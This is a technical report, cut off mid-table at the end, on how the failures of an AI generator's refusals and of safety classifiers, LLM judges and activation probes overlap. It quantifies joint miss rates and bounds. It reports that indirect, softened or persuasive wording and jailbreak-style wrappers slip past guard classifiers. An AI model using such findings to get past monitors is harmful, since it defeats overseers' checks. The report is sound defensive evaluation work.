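A generator may say it is declining and then help anyway, which is a concern for integrators. If it does this mainly when it is close to refusing, the output classifier would do worst on the very failures it is meant to catch. Feng and colleagues inserted the refusal phrases themselves and didn't measure how often generators produce such mixed answers, so the effect on the joint failure rate is unknown.

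### Rules and language-model judges

Yang studied AI agents, which can run commands or change files as well as write text. Before an agent acts, a safeguard can inspect the proposed action and allow it, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. Yang assumes that the agent is already compromised, so the study includes no refusals by a generator. It compares different kinds of classifier, so it can help in deciding what sort of component to put behind a language model.

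The test set has 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One of the five safeguards is a rule layer of 174 hand-written text patterns. The other four, called judges, are general-purpose language models that receive the action and return a verdict. Three are Claude models from Anthropic, and the fourth is GPT-5.5 from OpenAI.

Two of the Claude judges each missed 59 of the 560 actions (10.5%). If their failures were independent, both would miss the same action about six times (1.1%). Both missed 29 (5.2%), a correlation (φ) of about 0.43. The rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions and shared seven misses (1.3%) with one of these judges, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Misses were significantly correlated in all six pairs of judges, but in none of the four pairs of a judge with the rule layer.

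Language-model judges also share errors outside safety. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on almost none. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of ten was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

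The result for the rule layer rests on only seven shared misses. The 95% confidence interval for the joint rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the product estimate. Yang's formal test did not establish near-independence between the rule layer and any of the judges. On another team's collection of 598 risky shell commands, where every safeguard missed most cases, the rule layer and the judges were about midway between independence and the strongest possible dependence.

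Yang also couldn't say why the judges' failures overlap. Some actions are harder than others for every judge, which accounts for 32% to 62% of the excess joint failures, depending on how difficulty is measured. Disguised commands defeated pairs of judges less often than other commands did, although Yang had suspected that disguising a command might defeat several judges at once. Karne's study is more informative here, because changing one property of a request changed what both components did.

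### Multiplication-equivalent layers

A joint failure rate of 5.2% doesn't show by itself how much the second judge contributed. Yang therefore converts it into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint rate. Each of these imaginary layers fails at the geometric mean of the real error rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. With g for this mean, the formula is

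equivalent layers = ln(joint failure rate) / ln(g).

For the two Claude judges, g is 10.5%, the share of actions that one such layer would miss. Two such layers with independent failures would miss 1.1%. The judges actually both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to 1.32 layers on a scale where two independent layers always score 2.

The lowest possible score is 1 only if both layers have the same error rate. Otherwise it is higher, so Yang reports the minimum next to each score. In the running example, the error rates are 5% and 10% and the joint rate is 2.5%, so the generator and the classifier together have a score of 1.39 layers, and the minimum is 1.13.

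When Yang counts a referral to a person as a miss, any two judges are equivalent to between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, and all four together are equivalent to 1.65. The rule layer with one judge is equivalent to between 1.86 and 2.09. Applying the formula to the table of Karne's plain requests gives between 1.3 and 1.6 layers for Gemma with one classifier. The two studies tested very different things, but on this measure Gemma with one classifier looks more like a pair of judges than a judge with a rule layer.

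A high score doesn't make a layer useful. On 87 harmful actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which the standard rules don't target, the rule layer missed 52.9%. A layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two layers' misses were independent.

A layer's own accuracy is also a poor guide to how much it adds to a stack. Yang added a pack of cloud rules, which lowered the rule layer's miss rate on the 560 actions from 13.9% to 11.1%. The pack caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed, because the judges already caught nearly all the actions that the new rules covered. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of the actions, caught a few that the judges had missed. An integrator who bought the cloud pack because it lowered the attested miss rate would have gained nothing from it in this stack.

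### When a judge passes the decision to a person

In the 5.2% and 1.3% figures, a "review" verdict counts as a catch, which is reasonable if someone is available to review the action and reliably stops it. With no reviewer available, a "review" verdict stops nothing. Yang repeated every analysis with reviews counted as misses.

Whether reviews counted as catches or misses mattered most for GPT-5.5, which referred 47 of the 560 actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4%, the lowest of the four judges, when reviews counted as catches, and 9.8% when they counted as misses. Its errors also seemed less correlated with the Claude judges' errors when reviews counted as catches. It appeared to catch 21 actions that all three Claude judges missed, but it blocked only 13 of them and referred the other eight for review.

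Five of Yang's conclusions changed with the counting rule, and each time counting escalations as catches favoured the judge that escalated most. A supplier attesting a miss rate for a classifier that can escalate should therefore state how it counted escalations. An integrator whose application has no reviewer needs the rate that counts escalations as misses.

Yang also found that Claude Opus 4.8 had served 50 of the 112 batches requested from Claude Opus 5. For 36 of those 50, the only evidence of the switch was a field recording the model used for each call. Error rates can differ greatly between versions. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run under somewhat different conditions. But Sonnet 4.6 also raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with four for Sonnet 5. The overlap between judges varied less than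 their error rates. In the later run, which fixed all three Claude versions, pairs of judges were still worth between 1.20 and 1.37 layers.

### Combinations that neither study tested

On Yang's evidence, the most promising combination is a generator that refuses harmful requests plus a rule layer that doesn't use a language model. Neither study measured this, because Yang had no refusing generator and Karne had no rule layer. Karne's results give some reason for doubt, because rules that match text patterns also depend on wording and may miss a request that only implies its aim. Yang's judges were all general chat models, so the study also doesn't show how much the failures of two specialised guardrail classifiers would overlap.

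Karne sent every request in English, as a single message and without a system prompt. The generator might answer different requests in long conversations, in other languages or under an integrator's own instructions. Neither study measured how often an output classifier misses harmful answers from the particular generator it protects. No attacker was adapting to the safeguards, so the results provide little evidence about someone who searches for requests that defeat both.

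Both test sets also consist of examples that researchers selected or wrote, in proportions that may not match real use. For Gemma and Llama Guard 3, the joint failure rate was about 0.9% with blunt wording and 50% with indirect wording. An integrator that doesn't know how its users phrase harmful requests can't tell where its own rate would fall between these two figures.

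## Does a shared base model make the failures more alike?

All four of Karne's text classifiers missed more of the requests that Google's Gemma answered than of those it refused, even though the classifiers come from four different developers, none of them Google. Failures can therefore coincide without a common origin, but a common origin might make them coincide more often. Developers usually make a classifier by fine-tuning a pretrained language model, called the base model, and they tend to start from one of their own, so integrators will often encounter a classifier and a model that share a base. The evidence so far doesn't show that sharing a base model adds much to the dependence, but no published experiment seems to isolate its effect.

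### What the components can share

A classifier's name often shows its family. Llama Guard 3 8B belongs to Meta's Llama 3 family, ShieldGemma to Google's Gemma, Qwen3Guard to Alibaba's Qwen3 and gpt-oss-safeguard to OpenAI's gpt-oss. But a family contains models of several sizes, each with its own weights. Qwen3Guard 8B and the generator Qwen3-32B probably learned from much the same text, but they don't share a base model in the strict sense.

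Instead of using a separate classifier, an integrator can also prompt the generator itself to judge requests or attach an activation probe to it. These arrangements differ in what the guardrail shares with the generator.

| Arrangement | What the two components share | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier from the generator's base model | pretraining data and starting weights | fine-tuning data and final weights |
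| Classifier from the same family, in another size | probably most of the pretraining data | all weights |
| Generator prompted as judge | all weights, including the effects of safety training | the instructions in the prompt |
| Activation probe on the generator | everything the generator computes up to the layer the probe reads | the small classifier on top and its training examples |

Two components with the same base model start out with the same gaps. If the pretraining text contained little of some language or slang, the model may not represent a harmful request in it as harmful. But fine-tuning can close such gaps. Karne's retraining removed most of Qwen3Guard's misses on indirect requests that had been answered, so the base model had not made those misses inevitable.

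A model used as both generator and judge has the same safety training in both roles, and may treat blunt wording as a sign of harm in both. But judging a request is a different task from answering it, so the model may flag a request that it would have answered.

Components with different base models can still fail in similar ways if they share training data. Developers of unrelated classifiers can train on the same public dataset, such as WildGuardMix, and the classifiers can then learn the same shortcut.

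### Shared mistakes on exam questions

The broadest evidence on lineage comes from exam questions, not harmful requests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Pairs from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same architecture 7.6 points more often. Models with the same architecture don't necessarily share a base model, because two companies can each train the same design from scratch.

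In another collection, of 71 models, two models agreed only 2.2 points more often if they came from the same developer. Accuracy mattered far more. Agreement was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Models from different developers can also have a relationship that isn't apparent. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra, a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

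These percentages can't be converted into φ because they measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Two models can give the same wrong answer more often without both being wrong more often. A generator and a classifier each have only one way to fail on a harmful request, so the integrator needs to know how often both fail.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that is closer to φ. They built it on an older one called error consistency:

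error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Agreement here is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were independent. In the running example, both components fail on 25 requests and both succeed on 875, so they agree on 90%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 86%. The error consistency is therefore 0.04 / 0.14, or about 0.29, close to the φ of 0.31. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly. By this measure, the mistakes of leading models become more similar as the models become more capable. An integrator who upgrades both components could therefore see both error rates fall while φ rises, even if the components come from different developers.

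Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjustment for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

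This is a reason not to use the generator as its own judge, though perhaps a weaker one for harm than for facts. A judge that shares the generator's false belief can't detect the resulting mistake. But harmful instructions may contain no mistakes, in which case the judge has to detect the harm itself, which is a different skill.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found across 20 open models that jailbreaks tend to transfer more between models with similar internal representations (*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*).

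### Judges from different companies

Besides its panel of ten judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested six leading models by having each choose the better response in 400 pairs. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.42 for judges from different providers and 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google. If a common origin were the main cause of shared errors, judges from different providers should have made fairly independent errors.

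Mixing strong and weak judges made a much bigger difference, with a correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. Unequal error rates limit how high φ can be, but at the average rates of about 11% and 34% the maximum is about 0.49, so this doesn't explain the low figure. Adjusting for how hard each item was for the open models barely changed the correlation among the leading models. The leading models seem to share errors because they are similarly capable, although the experiment can't confirm this.

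The panel of ten judges consisted of five open models, each with two prompts, so judges with the same weights can be compared with judges with different ones. Error correlations between judges from the same model family were 0.08 lower than between judges from different families on one data set and 0.19 higher on another. Two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, above the average of 0.24 for different models but well below 1.

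A classifier can also share errors with language models from other families. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares the Decider, a classifier that Perplexity fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The Decider grades essays, chat replies and other texts against written criteria. On its most confident errors, the other judges gave the same wrong verdict 86.5% of the time, compared with the 47.9% expected if the errors were independent.

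Some of this overlap may come from the human labels. If the human graders followed conventions that the written criteria leave out, all the judges will appear wrong on the same items. The same problem can inflate a joint failure rate. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 requests in the running example are actually harmless. A good generator answers them and a good classifier lets them through, so 10 of the 25 joint failures in the example would not be real failures. Usually few requests get past both components, so it is worth checking them by hand.

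### What a probe reads

An activation probe uses only the generator's internal activations, but it could still help if those activations indicate that a request is harmful even when the generator answers it. Latent Guard, one of the classifiers in Karne's study, relies on this possibility. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested it on 15 open models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and AI2.

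They describe a probe's score as a mixture:

score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise.

The judgment reflects how harmful the request is, and the plan reflects how likely the model is to refuse it. A score that consists mostly of the plan can't catch a request that the model has no tendency to refuse. Nobody can calculate a and b from the score, because the judgment and the plan both depend on the same request.

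Mishra and colleagues built 38 classifiers of activations, which they call readers. These included linear probes, small neural networks, versions of Latent Guard and some readers designed to track refusal. Each reader took the activations either at the last word of the user's request or at the last position before the model's reply.

To find out whether a reader follows its own model's plan, they compared two models, A and B, on the requests that one refused and the other answered. Let π(A) be the chance that A's reader gives a higher score to a request that A refused than to one that A answered, and define π(B) likewise. Then

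Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1.

Π would be 0 if both readers gave every request the same score, because any gain in predicting A's refusals would be offset by an equal loss in predicting B's. Π is positive when each reader's scores track its own model's refusals more closely than the other model's. For comparison, using the model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal as the score gives a Π of 0.45 to 0.49.

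On 1,048 prompts, Latent Guard's median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. The earlier reading was therefore almost the same for every model, while the later one followed each model's own decision.

The detection test used 1,712 harmful requests and 536 harmless ones. The harmful requests included slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments and jailbreak-style wrappers. Some of the harmless requests had the same wrappers, and others contained violent-sounding words. Mishra and colleagues set each reader's threshold separately for each model, so that the reader flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused, a median of 4.5%.

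| Detector | Harmful requests caught, median over 15 models |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 22.5% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 31.5% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |

The later read caught about 44% and refusal about 32%, a gap of 12 points, but the median gain within a model was 7.4 points. The later read was clearly better than refusal in 12 models and clearly worse in none, while the earlier Latent Guard read was clearly worse than refusal in 13.

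The gain depended on how closely a reader followed the model's decision. Readers with a Π of at least 0.25 beat refusal by 4 to 10 points, while those with a Π of at most 0.18 gained no more than 3. No reader had a Π between those values. When Mishra and colleagues trained a linear probe at the later position on more examples of harm, it followed the decision less closely and went from a gain of 8.2 points to a loss of 2.5. If the probe had been detecting harm, more examples should have helped. Latent Guard's original training set contains harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so the contrast it learns between harmful and harmless requests is also a contrast between refused and answered ones.

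Part of the gain also comes from the way the study counted refusals. It counted a reply as a refusal only if the reply contained a phrase from a list. Of 135 audited replies that this rule had counted as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. The later read often flagged requests that the model was already partly refusing. It also reproduced the model's unnecessary refusals. When Qwen3-8B declined to write a plan to "assassinate procrastination", the later read was the only detector in that comparison to flag the request.

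The earlier read is more independent, but rewording affects it badly. The word-frequency classifier ranked harm better than the original Latent Guard in all 15 models. Linear probes with 2,000 training examples of each kind did better, but overall they only matched classifiers trained on the same examples without the generator's activations. Their one clear advantage was on persuasively worded requests. They could also be trained to disregard violent-sounding words, but at the threshold needed to benefit from this, the linear probe flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrappers.

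The later read caught 18% of the harmful requests that the generator answered, a conditional miss rate of 82%, and 94% of those that the generator refused. Llama Guard 3, a separately trained classifier, caught 19% of the answered requests. A rough calculation from the medians gives a φ of about 0.76 for the later read and 0.61 for Llama Guard 3, yet their joint failure rates are nearly the same. The later read has the higher φ because it catches more of the requests that the generator refuses anyway, which makes no difference to an integrator.

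Using several such detectors together gave little protection against persuasive wording. Of 750 persuasively worded harmful requests, Llama-3-8B answered 366 that Llama Guard 3 and both Latent Guard reads all missed. Gemma-3-12B answered 411 such requests, and Qwen3-8B answered 568. The phrase-based rule also overstates these counts.

Mishra and colleagues tested no probe that combines several positions and no model with more than 32 billion parameters. Their results also don't cover probes that keep reading while the model writes.

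### Probes in production systems

Google has added probes to production versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic compared a probe with two external text classifiers on conversations from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. The probe's scores were less correlated with those of one external classifier than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with an external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers.

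This is good evidence for pairing a probe with a text classifier. It is weaker evidence for pairing a probe with the generator's refusals, because the correlations are between classifiers. A probe might differ from text classifiers partly because it detects that the generator is about to refuse, which adds little to the refusal itself. But Anthropic's probe runs throughout the reply, so it can react to harmful content that the generator has started to write, whereas Mishra and colleagues' readers stop before the first word.

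### Qwen3Guard with a Qwen generator

Karne's replication on a second generator is a small test of whether a fine-tuned classifier's failures are more like those of a generator from the same model family. The same classifiers, with the same thresholds, scored the same requests for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B. Qwen3Guard is the only classifier from the same family as one of the generators, Qwen3-32B.

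The ratios below again compare the share of refused requests that were flagged with the share of answered requests that were flagged, for indirectly worded requests. The last two columns cover the requests that a generator answered only when they were worded more softly, 344 for Gemma and 470 for Qwen.

| Classifier | Ratio, Gemma | Ratio, Qwen | Softened requests missed, Gemma | Softened requests missed, Qwen |
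|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 2.1 | 1.4 | 71% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 93% | 90% |
| WildGuard | 1.4 | 1.3 | 51% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 1.1 | 1.0 | 44% | 41% |

Qwen3Guard did better with the Qwen generator than with Gemma, whereas it should have done worse if sharing a model family made failures more alike. Its ratio fell, and its miss rate on softened requests dropped by nine points, more than any other classifier's. Calculated from Karne's rounded figures, its φ on indirect requests fell from about 0.3 with Gemma to about 0.13 with Qwen.

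The change of generator explains at least part of this. Qwen3-32B answers far more of the indirect requests than Gemma does, so the two sets of answered requests differ, and the ratio falls for every classifier. φ as a share of its maximum roughly halves for both Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, although Llama Guard 3 belongs to neither generator's family. The comparison therefore shows no sign of a family effect, but it is too weak to rule one out. It includes only one same-family pair, the two models in that pair have different weights, and none of the four classifiers belongs to the Gemma family. Karne recommends that a fuller study test several generators with several classifiers in every combination.

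### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The simplest version needs two base models, A and B, of similar size and ability. The experimenter fine-tunes a classifier from each with the same examples and settings, and sets both thresholds to the same false alarm rate. Both classifiers then score the same harmful requests, and the experimenter compares each one's misses with the answers of two generators, one from each base model. This gives four values of φ; those below are invented.

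| | Generator from A | Generator from B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier from A | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Classifier from B | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The average φ is 0.325 for pairs that share a base model and 0.225 for the others. With the running example's error rates of 5% and 10%, this difference of 0.10 would raise the joint failure rate from about 2.0% to about 2.6%.

All four combinations are necessary. With only the top row, the gap between 0.35 and 0.20 might arise because generator B answers requests that are easier for any classifier to recognise. A gap in the left column alone might arise because classifier A is worse than classifier B at recognising the requests generator A answers. Comparing the two diagonals cancels differences that belong to one generator or one classifier alone. Because φ also depends on the error rates, the two generators should answer similar shares of the requests.

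If the generators are the developers' own chat models, a higher φ could come from each developer's safety training instead of the base model. Fine-tuning both generators on the same refusal examples would remove this difference in safety training. Mishra and colleagues' Π makes a similar crossed comparison for activation readers by checking whether each reader follows its own model more than another model. The generator-as-judge arrangement would need no extra training, because each generator could judge the requests for itself and for the other.

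The test would need many requests. At the running example's rates, about 25 of 1,000 requests get past both components, give or take five by chance. That variation alone makes φ uncertain by about 0.08, which is nearly as large as the effect in the table. With 10,000 requests, the uncertainty falls to about 0.02. The experimenter should also train each classifier with several random seeds, because the two Qwen judges that differed only in their seed still made many different errors.

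## What can be guaranteed with no assumption about dependence?

An integrator that knows nothing about how the two components' failures overlap can still bound the joint failure rate. If the jailbreak rate is 5% and the miss rate is 10%, the joint rate is between 0% and 5%. These bounds hold for any φ and any base models, as long as the two rates are accurate for the requests in question. Narrowing this wide range requires more information than the two rates.

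### The Fréchet bounds

Let k be the number of requests in the running example on which both components fail. The two error rates fix the totals in the table below, so k determines all four cells.

| | Classifier misses | Classifier flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator answers | k | 50 − k | 50 |
| Generator refuses | 100 − k | 850 + k | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

No cell can be negative, so k can be any whole number from 0 to 50. If k is 0, the generator refuses all 100 requests that the classifier misses, and no harmful request gets an answer. If k is 50, the classifier misses every request that the generator answers, and the application would be just as safe without the classifier.

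The same argument works for any two error rates p1 and p2. If J is the joint failure rate, the four cells are J, p1 − J, p2 − J and 1 − p1 − p2 + J, as shares of all requests. None of them is negative exactly when

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(p1, p2).

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. George Boole described them in *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935.

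In the running example, it may be true that at most 1% of harmful requests get past both components, but this doesn't follow from the two rates, because the table with k = 50 fits them equally well. The lowest limit that does follow is 5%. Even if each supplier tested a million requests, the two rates would be more precise but the overlap would be as unknown as before.

The lower limit on how often both fail is above zero only if their separate failure rates add up to more than 100%. For example, Gemma answered 52.6% of Karne's indirectly worded requests and Llama Guard 3 missed 85%, so the share that got past both had to be between 37.6% and 52.6%. The actual figure was about 50%.

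In R-BED, Srivastava tells evaluators to use the Fréchet bounds for any two controls unless someone has shown that the controls fail independently. Under R-BED, a claim about a rate is supported only if the upper confidence limit is no higher than a threshold the evaluator set before the test. Suppose an integrator sets a threshold of 1% for the joint failure rate. The claim remains unresolved if the guaranteed limit is 5%, even though the product estimate is 0.5%.

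Srivastava lists separate code, data, vendors and failure causes as evidence of independence. Separate vendors are weak evidence on their own, as the overlap between Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama Guard 3 showed. Recording both components' failures on the same requests would give much better evidence, but it would also measure the joint failure rate directly, so the integrator would no longer need to assume independence.

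### Three or more layers

For m layers with error rates p1 to pm, the bounds become

max(0, p1 + … + pm − (m − 1)) ≤ J ≤ min(p1, …, pm).

In *SAGE*, a proposed safety architecture for generative AI, Eslamimehr (2026) proves that the share of harmful requests that get past every detector is at most the share that get past the best one, because any request they all miss is one the best detector misses. The lower limit comes from adding up the detectors' catch rates. Detectors that catch 10%, 20% and 30% of harmful requests catch at most 60% between them, so at least 40% get past all three.

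Both limits can occur with any number of layers. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves this for the chance that every AI agent in a chain succeeds, and the same proof works for failures. The upper limit occurs when requests are ranked from hardest to easiest and each layer fails on the hardest ones, up to its own error rate. Every other layer then also fails on the requests that the best layer misses. The lower limit occurs when requests are arranged in a circle and each layer catches a continuous stretch that starts where the previous layer's stretch ends. If the stretches go all the way round, at least one layer catches each request. Otherwise, the lower limit is the share of requests that no stretch covers.

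Suppose the integrator in the running example adds a rule layer that misses 20% of harmful requests. The product estimate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, but the guaranteed limit is still 5%. Only a layer with an error rate below 5% would lower that limit, so adding ten more layers like this one wouldn't change it.

### False alarms

A harmless request fails if any one layer stops it, so the limits for false alarms are different. If f1 to fm are the layers' false alarm rates and F is the rate for the whole application, then

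max(f1, …, fm) ≤ F ≤ min(1, f1 + … + fm).

The application stops at least as many harmless requests as its strictest layer does, and at most the sum of what each layer stops, which counts a request twice if two layers stop it. For example, if the generator refuses 2% of harmless requests and the classifier blocks 1%, the application stops between 2% and 3% of them.

Assuming independence would give a false-alarm rate of 2.98%, which is almost the same as the guaranteed limit. For joint failures in the running example, the guaranteed limit is ten times the figure that assumes independence. This difference is typical when error rates are low, because independent rare events seldom coincide. The limit for false alarms is the sum of the two rates, and subtracting such a small overlap barely changes it. The joint failure rate is the overlap itself, so assuming independence makes it much lower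 than the guaranteed limit.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives an illustrative example of a care robot whose three layers fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time. However the failures are related, the chance that one or more layers fail is at most 23%, compared with 21.3% if the failures are independent. The chance that all three fail together is at most 5%, compared with 0.04% under independence.

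Positive dependence makes it less likely that at least one component fails, but more likely that both do. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) considers two steps that each fail 5% of the time, with a correlation (φ) of about 0.3. Compared with independence, the chance that at least one fails drops from 9.75% to 8.33%, while the chance that both fail rises from 0.25% to 1.67%. If either layer can block a request, an integrator would therefore want false alarms to overlap and misses not to. False alarms occur on harmless requests and misses on harmful ones, so measuring one overlap doesn't reveal the other.

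### The requests that the limit covers

The upper limit on joint failures holds as long as the one error rate the integrator uses as the limit applies to the harmful requests that users actually send. If the generator answers 5% of those requests, the joint failure rate on them is at most 5%, even if nobody has tested the classifier on anything similar. The lower limit holds only if both components' error rates apply to those requests.

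Choosing the smaller rate is risky when the two tests used different requests, since it may be smaller only because its test was easier. Gemma answered 1.9% of Karne's bluntly worded requests, and Llama Guard 3 missed 85% of the indirect ones. An integrator with only these two figures might take 1.9% as the upper limit on the joint failure rate. If its users word their requests indirectly, the joint rate is about 50%, roughly 26 times that figure. Only the 85% applies to those requests, and it is a correct but very weak limit.

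With an output classifier, the integrator should normally use the jailbreak rate, because the classifier's miss rate isn't a share of requests.

The classifier improves the guarantee if the generator gets worse. Suppose the integrator's own system prompt makes the generator answer 30% of harmful requests instead of 5%. An input classifier doesn't receive that prompt, so its 10% miss rate still applies, and the joint failure rate can't exceed 10%, compared with a limit of 30% without the classifier.

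Bhardwaj and colleagues include this condition in the certificate. Each certificate gives a guaranteed figure, the assumptions behind it and its scope, which covers the mix of tasks, the model versions and how the components fit together. The guarantee doesn't apply outside that scope. They don't know how quickly a certificate loses its value as use changes, which matters most if users deliberately look for requests that get through.

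### The smaller of two confidence limits

The 5% is a measured rate, and the true rate may be higher. In the running example, the upper 95% confidence limits are 6.3% for the generator and 11.7% for the classifier. An integrator that looks at both results and then picks the smaller limit for the joint failure rate may be wrong with a probability of up to 10%, rather than the 5% that a 95% limit allows.

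If the joint failure rate is higher than the smaller limit, it is higher than at least one component's limit. That component's true error rate is at least as high as the joint rate, so it must be above the limit too. The probability that a true error rate is above its limit is at most 5% for the generator and at most 5% for the classifier, so the probability that at least one is above its limit is at most the sum, 10%, even if the two test results depend on each other.

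The error can come close to 10% if the two true rates are equal. Suppose both components fail on the same 5% of requests, making the joint failure rate 5% too, and the suppliers test them on separate random samples. Each supplier has up to a 5% chance of a result so good that its limit falls below 5%, so the chance that at least one gets such a result can reach 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If the classifier's true rate is 10% instead, its limit will almost never fall below 5% and the error stays near 5%, but the integrator doesn't know the true rates.

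One solution is to decide which component's limit to use before seeing the results, because then only an error in that limit matters. Another is to calculate both limits at 97.5% confidence, so that the chance of either being wrong is at most 5%. In the running example, this raises the generator's limit only from 6.3% to 6.5%. For a component with no failures, showing that the error rate is below 1% would take 368 tests instead of 299.

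Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction. With three layers, each limit needs a confidence of about 98.3%. Bhardwaj and colleagues divide a 5% error among up to 14 measured quantities. They warn that adding another quantity widens the intervals for all the others unless the evaluator has fixed the maximum number in advance. The limit on false alarms needs the same correction, because the sum of two upper limits may be too low if either limit is too low.

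To recalculate a limit, the integrator needs the numbers of tests and failures. If a supplier's statement gives only a 95% limit, the integrator can still use the smaller of the two limits, but should claim only 90% confidence in it.

Comparing products creates the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose ten classifiers have the same true miss rate and each supplier tests its own on a separate sample. The chance that at least one of the ten 95% limits is below that rate can be as high as 40%. If any are, an integrator that chooses the classifier with the lowest limit will choose one of them. The integrator can avoid this by testing the chosen classifier again on new requests.

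### Does the limit undervalue the classifier?

Critics can object that a limit like this is too loose to be useful. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the assumption-free figure for their chains of agents "right and useless". If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, the guaranteed chance that all four succeed is zero, although independence would give 32%. Srivastava also lists the width of the Fréchet bounds among R-BED's limitations.

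In the running example, the limit on joint failures is 5% with or without the classifier, and it would still be 5% if the classifier missed 90% of harmful requests. Adding a classifier that blocks 1% of harmless requests also raises the limit on false alarms from 2% to 3%, so an integrator that considered only guaranteed figures would never buy the classifier.

That would usually be a mistake. On Karne's plainly worded requests, the guaranteed limit was 1.4 to 3.7 times the actual joint failure rate, depending on the classifier, so the classifiers did stop a good share of what Gemma answered. The product estimate was too low by a factor of two to five. Neither figure is a good estimate, but an integrator that relies on the limit will not overstate its system's safety.

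The limit also can't help an integrator choose between classifiers. It is 5% both for one that misses 25 of the 50 answered requests and for one that misses 15. It shows only how little anyone can conclude about the overlap from two separate rates. Lowering the limit takes more data, because some pattern of failures fits all the available data and reaches the limit exactly. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that people tend to respond to a loose limit by saying that the truth is surely much better, but the available data can't establish this.

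Their experiment shows that real components can come close to this worst case. Two agents worked one after the other on tasks such as refunds and transaction checks. Ordinary code, not a language model, decided whether each agent had broken its rules. The first agent ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model, a smaller Mistral model or a Google model, with 6,000 tasks for each combination.

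| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Product estimate | Both fail | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 37.2% |
| Same company, smaller model | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 39.3% |
| Google model | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 36.9% |

In all three combinations, the joint failure rate was within four percentage points of the upper limit and at least about twice the product estimate. Changing the model reduced the dependence, but choosing one from a different company had no consistent further effect. The new models also differed in ability, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of having similar ability.

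These agents were doing office tasks, not refusing or flagging harmful requests, so their figures don't predict how much a generator's failures overlap with a classifier's. The second agent also received the first one's output, so the first agent's mistakes may have caused some of the second's failures. That can't explain all the dependence, because Bhardwaj and colleagues also found strong dependence between agents that never saw each other's work.

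## What further information tightens the guarantee?

In the running example, the two overall error rates allow anything from 0 to 50 joint failures in 1,000 requests. An integrator can reduce the upper limit by learning which requests each component fails on, how strongly the failures can be correlated, or how often parts of a longer stack fail together. The integrator can also reduce it if one component is so simple that it may never fail.

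### Separate rates for different kinds of request

Suppliers can report a separate error rate for each stratum, a class of requests such as one topic or one style of wording. Suppose half of the 1,000 requests are about fraud, half are about weapons, and the two components have different strengths.

| | 500 fraud requests | 500 weapons requests | All 1,000 |
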